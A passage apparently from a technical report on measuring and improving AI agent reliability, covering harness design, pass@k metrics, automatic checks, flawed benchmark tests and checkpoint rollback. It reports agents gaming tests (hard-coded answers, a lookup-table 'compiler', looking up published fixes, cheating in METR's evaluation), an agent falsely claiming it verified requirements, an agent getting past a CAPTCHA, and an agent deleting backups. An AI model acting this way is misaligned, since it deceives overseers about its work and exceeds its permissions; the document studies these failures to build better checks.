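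The studies are therefore compatible. Swapping one well-built harness for another often makes little difference to a strong model's success rate, but a mismatch between model and harness can lower it by tens of percentage points, and testing the harness with a different model may not reveal the problem. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a good match can also raise the success rate substantially on some kinds of task. A company that upgrades the model inside a working agent should test the new model with the agent's harness and rerun the old model for comparison.

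These comparisons all measure how many tasks an agent completes. A sandbox or an approval gate does not raise that number and may lower it, so two harnesses can get the same benchmark score even though one is much safer in use. Agent B lost little money because its harness blocked its access to customer records, a protection that completion rates do not measure.

### One success in k runs, or k successes in k runs

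Suppose an agent scores 80% with one run per task. It may succeed 80% of the time on every task, or it may always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. Two measures distinguish these cases. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. *pass^k* is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

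pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's result is the average of these values over its tasks. With five runs, the two agents look very different:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One run (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

The agent in the middle column can complete each task but does none of them reliably. The other agent fails at a fifth of the tasks, but a company that knows which ones can give them to a person.

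A tester can estimate both measures from a few runs. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, the five runs form ten possible pairs. All ten pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Only six contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

Which measure matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. Five attempts at the billing repair can run in separate copies of the code. If a good test can identify an attempt that works, pass@5 is close to the success rate of the whole system. An agent that sends refunds to five customers acts on every run, so all five have to be right.

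*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The best model, GPT-5.4, produced acceptable work on 16% of the tasks in a single run and on 13% in every one of three runs. If it had had the same 16% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 0.4% of them. GPT-5.4 must have succeeded on largely the same tasks each time, so a second or third attempt would not have fixed most of its failures. "Acceptable" meant roughly that a banker would want only light edits, and the bankers who rated the agents' work did not consider any of it ready to send as it was.

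### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made the broadest attempt so far to measure what a single score leaves out. The version of their study for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models as agents on 165 GAIA questions and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They dropped the other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

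Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent had to state how confident it was. The researchers also used a language model to look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

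The results cover four dimensions. *Consistency* is whether repeated runs produce similar outcomes. *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when wording or data formats change or tools fail. *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and *safety* is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

Across models released over 24 months, the combined reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA.

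Consistency was a weak point for every model. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

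Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result, because it gives a high score to a weak model that fails nearly every task. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its runs also scores high, at least 0.96, however its failures are spread. Low consistency therefore occurs in agents that succeed only some of the time, and better models could remove much of it by succeeding more often.

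In the robustness tests, most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" can get a different outcome.

Newer models were better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. However, a perfectly calibrated agent can still give no indication of which tasks it failed, for example if it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one. Newer models were generally better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they examined 45 Terminal-Bench tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in one harness. The agent finished 35 of them with a report, and in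 every report it claimed to have verified every requirement.

The most recent models broke rules less often than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The Princeton team reports safety separately from the combined score because an average can hide rare but severe harm. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity, so an agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of an overall average, that harm would lower the average by only 0.0025. Even a separate safety score would probably miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster such as agent A's, because the test has only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks.

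Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and they warn that others could give quite different results. Their study therefore can't distinguish an unreliable model from a harness that doesn't suit it. For instance, an agent would look inconsistent if it hung in some runs because its commands had no time limit, though adding one might fix the problem. The slow progress they report holds for the 15 models in those harnesses, but it is weaker evidence about what the same models could do in a system designed around their faults.

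### From the benchmark to the deployed system

Even a company that uses the same model and harness as the benchmark may not keep them the same for long. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. The study found no significant gain in score over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, so most updates probably have little effect on the success rate.

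The inputs usually change between the benchmark and deployment. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents fetched the bug's published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. A score that included such lookups would overstate how well an agent fixes a company's own bugs, which have no published fix. Lau and colleagues gave their agents somewhat fuller instructions than a junior banker would get, because the models did not know industry conventions. A manager who types the usual short request would probably get worse results. Reliability can also be higher in deployment, because a company may give its agent only routine work that is easier than the benchmark.

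Some benchmarks weigh failures by severity, though crudely. Yao and colleagues divide each task into parts and give credit for the parts that are right. About half of attempts on their 274 tasks scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but only 26% got everything right. In one task, 64 of 70 combinations of model and harness made the correct main decisions about a set of expense claims, but 21 of those 64 left out a rule they should have cited. Whether such work is nearly done or unusable depends on who receives it. The benchmark also gives a score of zero if the agent leaks sensitive data or tampers with protected files. This is sensible, but an agent that does nothing also scores zero, so a data leak and an empty folder get the same score.

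A higher score can come from behaviour that many companies would not want in a deployed system. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of them ended the run there, and the agent scored 0. The third automatically sent a message telling the agent to continue with the task. After the second such message, the agent installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and scored 1.

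A deployed system can be more or less reliable than its model's benchmark score suggests. Imagine two companies that deploy an agent that scores 80% on a benchmark. One uses it to repair software and has tests that catch 90% of the agent's failures. Out of every 100 repairs, 80 are right, 18 are sent to a programmer and 2 faulty ones reach customers. The other company uses the agent to handle refund requests, with no one checking its work. Customers phrase their requests in ways the benchmark did not cover, so the success rate falls to 70% and customers receive the wrong result on 30 of every 100 requests.

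The repair agent and the refund agent both score 80% on the benchmark, but wrong results take effect in 2% of repairs and 30% of refund requests. The repair system is therefore far more reliable than its agent's score suggests, and the refund system is less reliable. Suppose, though, that a faulty repair can cost $100,000, while the payment system refuses any refund above $50. The expected loss is then as much as $2,000 per repair and at most $15 per refund request, so the repair system is much less safe despite being more reliable.

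## Tests and other automatic checks

The tests at the repair company catch 90% of the agent's faulty repairs. A *check* is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an agent's work. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong work that it accepts, in this case 10%, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of right work that it rejects. Both need to be low, because a check that rejects everything accepts no faulty repairs but also blocks every good one.

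### Four kinds of check

A check can examine the form of the agent's output, the behaviour of its code, or the state its actions left behind. It can also use a model's opinion of the work.

| Kind | Example from the billing repair | Wrong work that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Every charge has a customer number and a numeric amount | A well-formed charge for the wrong amount |
| Behaviour | A made-up customer switches plans and the code charges the right sum | Mistakes on inputs that no test covers |
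| State | The payment database contains one charge per customer for the month | Damage outside the records that the check reads |
| Opinion | A second model reads the edit and grades it | Plausible code with a subtle mistake |

Some automatic checks, such as type checkers for code and schemas for data, check only the form of the work. A schema lists the fields that a piece of data must have. These checks take little computing power and rarely reject correct work, but they can miss a wrong amount if it is in the correct format.

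A *unit test* runs one function or feature by itself, while an *end-to-end test* runs the whole program as a user would. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe a web application whose rules for directing requests were in the wrong order. The unit tests passed, although the mistake could have broken the application in real use. A second agent found the mistake by using the application.

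For actions on other systems, such as booking a flight, the resulting state is usually the best thing to check.

An agent's own report of success is not a check, because the model writes it from the same context that led to any mistake. If an agent always reports success, as Kimi K3 did on the Terminal-Bench tasks it failed, its reports have a false acceptance rate of 100% and add no information. When an agent writes that the tests pass, the harness should run them itself and read the result.

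### What acceptance is worth

Users of an agent mostly need to know how much of the accepted work is right. This depends on the check's two error rates and also on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *α* the false acceptance rate and *β* the false rejection rate. The check accepts p(1 − β) of all attempts correctly and (1 − p)α of them wrongly, so

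P(right, given accepted) = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong work and rejects 5% of right work. For 1,000 attempts by two agents, one right 70% of the time and the other 10%:

| | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 665 | 95 |
| Wrong and accepted | 60 | 180 |
| Right and rejected | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong and rejected | 240 | 720 |
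| Share of accepted work that is right | 92% | 35% |

The check is the same in both columns, but most of the weaker agent's work that passes is wrong. The share of passing work that is wrong also rises when one agent moves from easy tasks to hard ones. A passing test is therefore less reliable evidence that the work is correct on hard tasks, where the agent most needs checking.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − β)/α, which is 4.75 for this check. For 99% of accepted work to be right, the check could accept at most 2.2% of the first agent's wrong work and about 0.1% of the second's. Reducing false rejections would hardly help. Eliminating them would leave the share of the first agent's accepted work that is right still rounding to 92%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 96%.

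Checks that rely on a model's opinion can be much less accurate than this example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the models accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.8. If an agent were right 70% of the time, 81% of its accepted answers would be right. The answers came from a 2024 model, and newer judges may do better, but a company should measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it.

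### Retrying until the test passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why there is a limit to what a mediocre language model agent can gain by retrying until its work passes a check. Each new attempt is as likely as the last to pass the check despite being wrong, so retrying produces more accepted work without making that work more trustworthy.

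Iyengar gives the exact formula. If each attempt passes with probability *s*, and a share *q* of passing attempts is right, the chance of ending up with a right result within N attempts is

P(right result) = q × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, this approaches *q* but never exceeds it. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the agent that is right 10% of the time delivers about 10 right results and 18 wrong ones. With up to ten attempts at each, it delivers 33 right results and 63 wrong ones, and the share that is right stays at 35%.

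In practice, retrying can lower that share, because the easy tasks pass early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Of the work that passes on the first attempt, 76% is right, compared with 63% on the second, 50% on the third and 42% on the fourth. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after the third attempt even if computing is free.

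Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They let models retry until a solution passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether it was right. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. One wrong solution was for a task to pick out the positive numbers in a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

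The argument assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. If the harness shows the agent the error message from a failed test, the next attempt may be better, which raises *p*. But the agent may also learn to pass the test without fixing the program, which raises *α*.

A better model usually makes work that passes automatic checks more trustworthy, even though its mistakes are harder to catch. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. If the first model is right 10% of the time, the second is right 90% of the time, and the tests reject no correct solutions, then about 88% of the first model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the second's. A company that upgrades its model should measure again how often its checks accept wrong work, because that rate can rise.

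Developers can estimate how often a check accepts wrong work by putting known mistakes, such as old bugs, into the code. If the check rejects 60 out of 60 such mistakes, it probably accepts fewer than 5% of mistakes of that kind. The agent's own mistakes may be subtler than the planted ones, so people should also inspect a sample of the agent's work that passed the check.

False rejections matter most when the agent has only one attempt. In data from a coding agent, Iyengar found that filtering single attempts through a model's verdict cut the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded almost a quarter of the correct fixes. Filtering may still be worthwhile where a wrong fix would do serious damage, but it isn't if a person will read every fix anyway.

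### Where to place checks

A harness can run checks after each step, at milestones such as a finished feature, or before release. In a 100-step job, a mistake stays hidden for about 50 steps on average if the only check comes at the end, and for about five if a check runs after every tenth step. The agent may build other work on a mistake before it is found, so early checks tend to raise the share of errors that the system catches and repairs.

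Automatic checks also take time and cost money, and their false rejections add up. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct work and the errors are independent, ten checks will interrupt a flawless run about 40% of the time, and a hundred will almost always interrupt it. Many tests also fail, for good reason, on half-finished work. For example, an agent that renames a function in one file and then updates the files that use it will break the program for a few steps.

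It therefore makes sense to run fast checks of form after each edit, behaviour tests after each finished piece of work, and end-to-end tests before release. An irreversible action needs a check before the agent takes it, at any stage of the run. It also helps to check the state from which the agent starts. In an Anthropic harness that Prabaker and Wilson describe, each new session began with a quick test that the program still ran, which made the agent less likely to build on a broken version.

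There is little evidence about how much frequent checks add. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the task completion rate was 1.5 to 9 percentage points higher with the harness that checked each step and could roll back than with the one that could do neither. But it did not test the checks without the rollback.

### A separate evaluator

Some requirements are hard to write as tests, such as whether a page is easy to use. In March 2026 Anthropic published a design by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran that uses a separate agent to judge such requirements. Agents he asked to grade their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

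The harness uses three agents. A *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A *generator* writes the program one feature at a time. An *evaluator* clicks through the running program in a browser as a user would, and also tests its API and the contents of its database. It then grades the feature on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score is too low, the feature fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

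Before the generator writes code for a feature, it proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor in one program. The evaluator checks behaviour and state and also gives its own assessment, much of which is based on tests it has run.

The separate evaluator had to be tuned before it was strict enough. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and after several rounds its grading was reasonable. He found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. But a separate evaluator that runs on the same model as the generator can still miss the same faults.

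He compared the full harness with a single agent on a request for a program to make retro video games. Phoenix (2026), in *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, gives the figures:

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with some faults |

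The comparison used one run of each setup, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The planner also specified a much larger program, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. For $200, he could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result, though he would have needed a good check to identify it.

A later run gives a better idea of what evaluation costs. Rajasekaran asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a music production program. He no longer divided the work into separate features, and he moved the evaluator to the end of each long building phase. According to Phoenix, the first building phase took a little over two hours and cost $71, while the first evaluation took about nine minutes and cost $3.24. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the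 record button did not record anything. The repairs took two more building phases and cost another $43, far more than the first evaluation. The evaluator could not hear the program's music, which was poor.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, but is unnecessary overhead on easier tasks. This makes sense because a check has few errors to catch when nearly all the work is right. The conclusion applies less well where a rare mistake would be very damaging.

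### When the tests are wrong

Two audits by OpenAI show how hard it is to write accurate tests, even for specialists. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each with tests that check whether an agent has fixed the bug. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

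An audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests would run only if the program contained a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests covered work outside the problem description. One description included a single bug, while the tests required fixes for three. The audit selected problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, were flawed.

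Such tests can also reward a model for remembering details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI identified 31 tasks as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, yet GPT-5.2 solved them. In one, the model's reasoning included details it remembered from the software's published release notes, which helped it guess a name that the tests required.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement identified 27.4% as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1%. Many tests were again too strict, but some were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The automated review found weak tests in 4.1% of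 tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

Most of the flaws OpenAI found therefore caused false rejections. Both audits started with tasks that showed signs of trouble, and the first considered only tasks that a model often failed. This probably made them better at finding overly strict tests than weak ones, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

A company's own tests may well have similar faults. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write a test to confirm one particular change, and such a test may reject other correct ways of making that change. Agents on these benchmarks cannot see the tests, but a coding agent at work that can read a failing test can at least find out what name the test requires.

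### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent that can read its tests can also write code that passes them and does little else. This is usually called *reward hacking*, after a training method in which a model learns to earn a numerical reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures it with 30 programming tasks, from a small data-reading program to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests that covered each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features in ways that the written specification required. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test could require both in one query.

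Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden pass rates, but none had a gap of zero. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds to improve their work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent submitted, as its compiler, a 2,900-line program that looked up stored answers to the test inputs.

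The gap between visible and hidden test results includes ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. The cause makes no difference to someone who needs a working database, but it does affect the remedy. More visible tests would expose ordinary mistakes, but they might give an agent that takes shortcuts more answers to store.

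Direct counts of shortcuts vary widely. *EvilGenie* (2025) recorded how often three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers into their programs. The rates ranged from 0% to 2.1% in one set of results and from 22.2% to 44.4% in another. Newer models often had lower rates, but the study could not rule out that they took this shortcut on harder tasks instead.

Agents can also look up an answer instead of working it out. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor audited SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the agent had reportedly retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when those sources were blocked. If these second-hand figures are right, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, and the original score overstated its ability by about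 14 points.

Shortcuts can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counted as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment or of methods that the task ruled out. The result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
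|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success treats an unsolved task as solved. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a customer, because an agent that cheats has not delivered the work. A company that checks only whether the tests pass would count cheating as success, as in the highest figure.

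Tests that the agent can neither read nor change make shortcuts harder. But hidden tests are fair only if the task description contains everything they require, and many SWE-bench problems did not meet this condition. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by confirming that a reference program passed both sets of tests for every task. Hidden tests also become less useful each time the harness reports a failure to the agent, because the agent can then fit its work to that test. A company should therefore keep some tests whose results only people see.

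## Checkpoints, rollback and actions that cannot be undone

When an agent's edit fails a test, the edit remains in the files. The harness can prompt the agent to repair it, or it can *roll back*, which means restoring a saved checkpoint and discarding everything the agent has done since. A rollback works even if nobody understands the mistake, as long as a check or a person detects it and the harness has a good state to restore. But a harness can save only what it controls, so it may be unable to undo an agent's changes to things that belong to other people.

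### What a checkpoint can cover

A checkpoint can cover the agent's *context*, including earlier tool calls and their results, and its *working environment*, meaning the files and running programs it works on. It cannot cover the *outside world*, such as bank accounts, inboxes and other companies' databases. For example, a harness can restore an earlier conversation or folder, but it cannot remove an email from a customer's inbox.

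A rollback has to restore the context and the working environment to the same point. Suppose an agent deletes a folder by mistake. If the harness restores only the conversation, the model's context will show the folder as still existing when it is gone. Restoring only the files brings the folder back but leaves the deletion in the context.

Shared systems are harder to classify. A company can copy its order database every night, but restoring last night's copy to undo an agent's mistake would also erase this morning's orders. A copy also helps only if the same mistake cannot destroy it. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted the storage volume that also held the backups.

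### The work that checkpoints save

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a check notices every error at once. Without checkpoints, each error sends the agent back to the start. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps it takes to get *n* right in a row. The agent first needs Eₙ₋₁ steps on average to get n − 1 right, and then takes one more. With probability 1 − p that step is wrong, and the agent has to start again:

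Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ

Solving for Eₙ gives (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / p. Starting from E₀ = 0, this adds up to

Eₙ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and starts over after every error, it needs about 15,100 steps on average to finish a 500-step task. This is because only about one attempt in 152 is free of errors, and the average attempt lasts about 99 steps.

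With a checkpoint every *m* steps, an error costs only the steps since the last checkpoint. The task becomes n/m short tasks, and the average is

(n / m) × (p⁻ᵐ − 1) / (1 − p)

For m = 10, that comes to about 529 steps. The agent makes mistakes as often as before, but it repeats only about 29 steps instead of 14,600.

Saving a state also takes time. The last column of the table assumes that each checkpoint costs as much as one step.

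| Checkpoint interval | Average steps, free checkpoints | Average steps, costly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,100 | 15,100 |
| 100 steps | 866 | 871 |
| 50 steps | 653 | 663 |
| 10 steps | 529 | 579 |
| 1 step | 505 | 1,005 |

Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint every *m* steps, each checkpoint takes as much work as *d* steps, and the error rate is *e* per step. Saving then adds about d/m to each step, and repeated work adds about em/2. The sum is smallest at m = √(2d/e), which is 14 steps here. The exact interval hardly matters, since any interval from 10 to 20 steps keeps the total work within about 1% of the minimum.

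### Errors that are already in the checkpoint

Agents and checks often detect errors late. If the harness saves a checkpoint every ten steps and an error is detected five steps after the agent made it, the newest checkpoint contains the error half the time. Rolling back to that checkpoint doesn't help, because every new attempt starts with the same error. If the harness keeps only the newest checkpoint, saving more often makes this worse, because a checkpoint saved after every step would always contain the error by the time it was detected.

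Keeping older checkpoints solves this with a modest increase in lost work. In the example, the average loss per error rises from about 5 steps to about 10. It is harder to find out which checkpoint is clean. If a test exposes the error, the harness can run that test on the saved states, starting in the middle and halving the range each time, and find the last good state among 50 in about six runs. This works only if the test gives meaningful results on unfinished work.

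Rollback is often the wrong remedy for an error found after a long delay. The faulty billing function went unnoticed until the first of the month. By then, returning to the state before the edit could discard weeks of good changes, so a programmer would do better to correct only the function.

### Restoring files and context together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and a snapshot of the agent's files at every model decision. An agent that gets stuck can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It reads the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again, so it does not resend an email that the agent sent before the checkpoint.

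The team tested it on 82 engineering tasks of their own, each with a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent received feedback about the first requirement that it had not met. The run ended if five submissions in a row failed at the same one. With GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with a record of past failures | 78.0% |
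| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

A partial rollback can be worse than none. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, the agent completed far fewer tasks than if it had carried on without a rollback. Leaving out the note was almost as harmful, probably because the model then received the same text as before and tended to make the same choice. Leaving the failed attempt in the context removed most of the benefit of rolling back, which fits the earlier evidence that models do worse when their context includes their own mistakes.

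In one task, the agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six had been damaged on purpose, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there created new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met every requirement.

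The benchmark suits rollback unusually well. The team designed the tasks so that doing the work in the wrong order would break something, and feedback after each submission largely solved the problem of noticing errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of about four tasks out of 89. Restarting achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain on the team's own tasks, and it needs only a clean copy of the starting state.

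Rollback does not rescue every failed run. AgentRewind recovered 15 of 50 runs that had already failed, while agents that simply continued recovered 4. The snapshots also omit parts of the working environment, including running processes and certain file permissions.

### When to roll back, and how far

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to give up on an attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer, a separate query to the same model. The reviewer examines the run whenever the agent asks for help and every four to eight steps, sooner if the previous review found signs of trouble. If it decides on a rollback, the system looks for the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause, then picks the latest checkpoint within that stretch that is free of the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

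Yu and colleagues measured the effect of each part on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. With Qwen3.8-27B as the model:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 70.1% |
| Notes on failures, no rollback | 75.6% |
| Rollback, no notes for the agent | 74.2% |
| Notes, and rollback to the very beginning | 71.6% |
| Notes, and a checkpoint chosen in one pass | 72.0% |
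| Full method | 79.7% |

Rolling back to a badly chosen point did more harm than good. An agent that only took notes completed more tasks than one that also restarted, presumably because restarting discarded good work and the number of steps was limited. The benefit also depends on the reviewing model. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, all variants scored between 33% and 37%.

Averaged across three benchmarks, the full method scored 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than the best alternative with each of the three models tested. It scored lower than an alternative only on the GAIA questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where it reached 50.7%, compared with 52.6% for Reflexion, an older method that retries with written notes but never restores a state. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left little room for a second attempt. Another likely reason is that looking up facts rarely damages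 anything, so there is little to restore. On ScienceWorld, the method used about 11 extra model queries per task to carry out an average of 1.3 rollbacks.

### What an agent should remember after a rollback

After a rollback, an agent that forgets the failed attempt may repeat it, but some of what it learned during that attempt is no longer true. In a simulated household task from the same study, an agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet. It searched three cabinets, found no soap bottle, took a spray bottle and put that on the toilet. The system restored the state from before the agent took the spray bottle but kept a list of what was in the cabinets. The agent then searched the countertop for the first time and found the soap bottle.

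| From the abandoned attempt | Example | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the agent did not change | Cabinet 1 contains a candle and a cloth | Keep |
| The state the agent had reached | The spray bottle is on the toilet | Discard |
| Observations that depend on undone actions | The third cabinet is empty | Check again |
| The reason for the failure | The agent took a spray bottle when it could not find soap | Keep, with the circumstances |
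| Actions in the outside world | The shop has received the payment | Keep in a record that the agent cannot change |

The circumstances matter because a lesson that is too general can rule out good options. "The soap bottle was not in the first three cabinets" is useful, but "there is no soap bottle in this room" would have made the task impossible.

The last row of the table applies to agents that act outside a simulation. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state does not include the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well. The harness therefore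 has to keep a separate record of approvals and payments that a rollback does not change. This record also has to link each request to its purchase, so that the harness can determine whether a request for approval after a rollback repeats the old purchase or starts a new one.

### Actions in the outside world

An agent arranging a business trip might have to buy a flight, reserve a hotel and email the itinerary to a client. Restoring a checkpoint would not undo any of these actions, but software engineers have three older techniques for handling them.

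The first problem is repetition. The agent asks the airline for a $400 ticket, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness does not know whether the airline sold the ticket, and if it sends the request again, the traveller may end up with two. The solution is to make the purchase *idempotent*, which means that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once:

1. The harness creates a unique code for this purchase, an *idempotency key*, and saves it where no rollback can erase it.
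2. It sends the key to the airline with the request.
3. The airline sells the ticket and stores the result under the key.
4. When no reply arrives, the harness sends the request again with the same key.
5. The airline finds the key and returns the stored result without selling a second ticket.

This works only if the airline supports such keys and the retry uses the same one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 with a reference number it made up. The agent then crashes on a malformed reply from another service, and its harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

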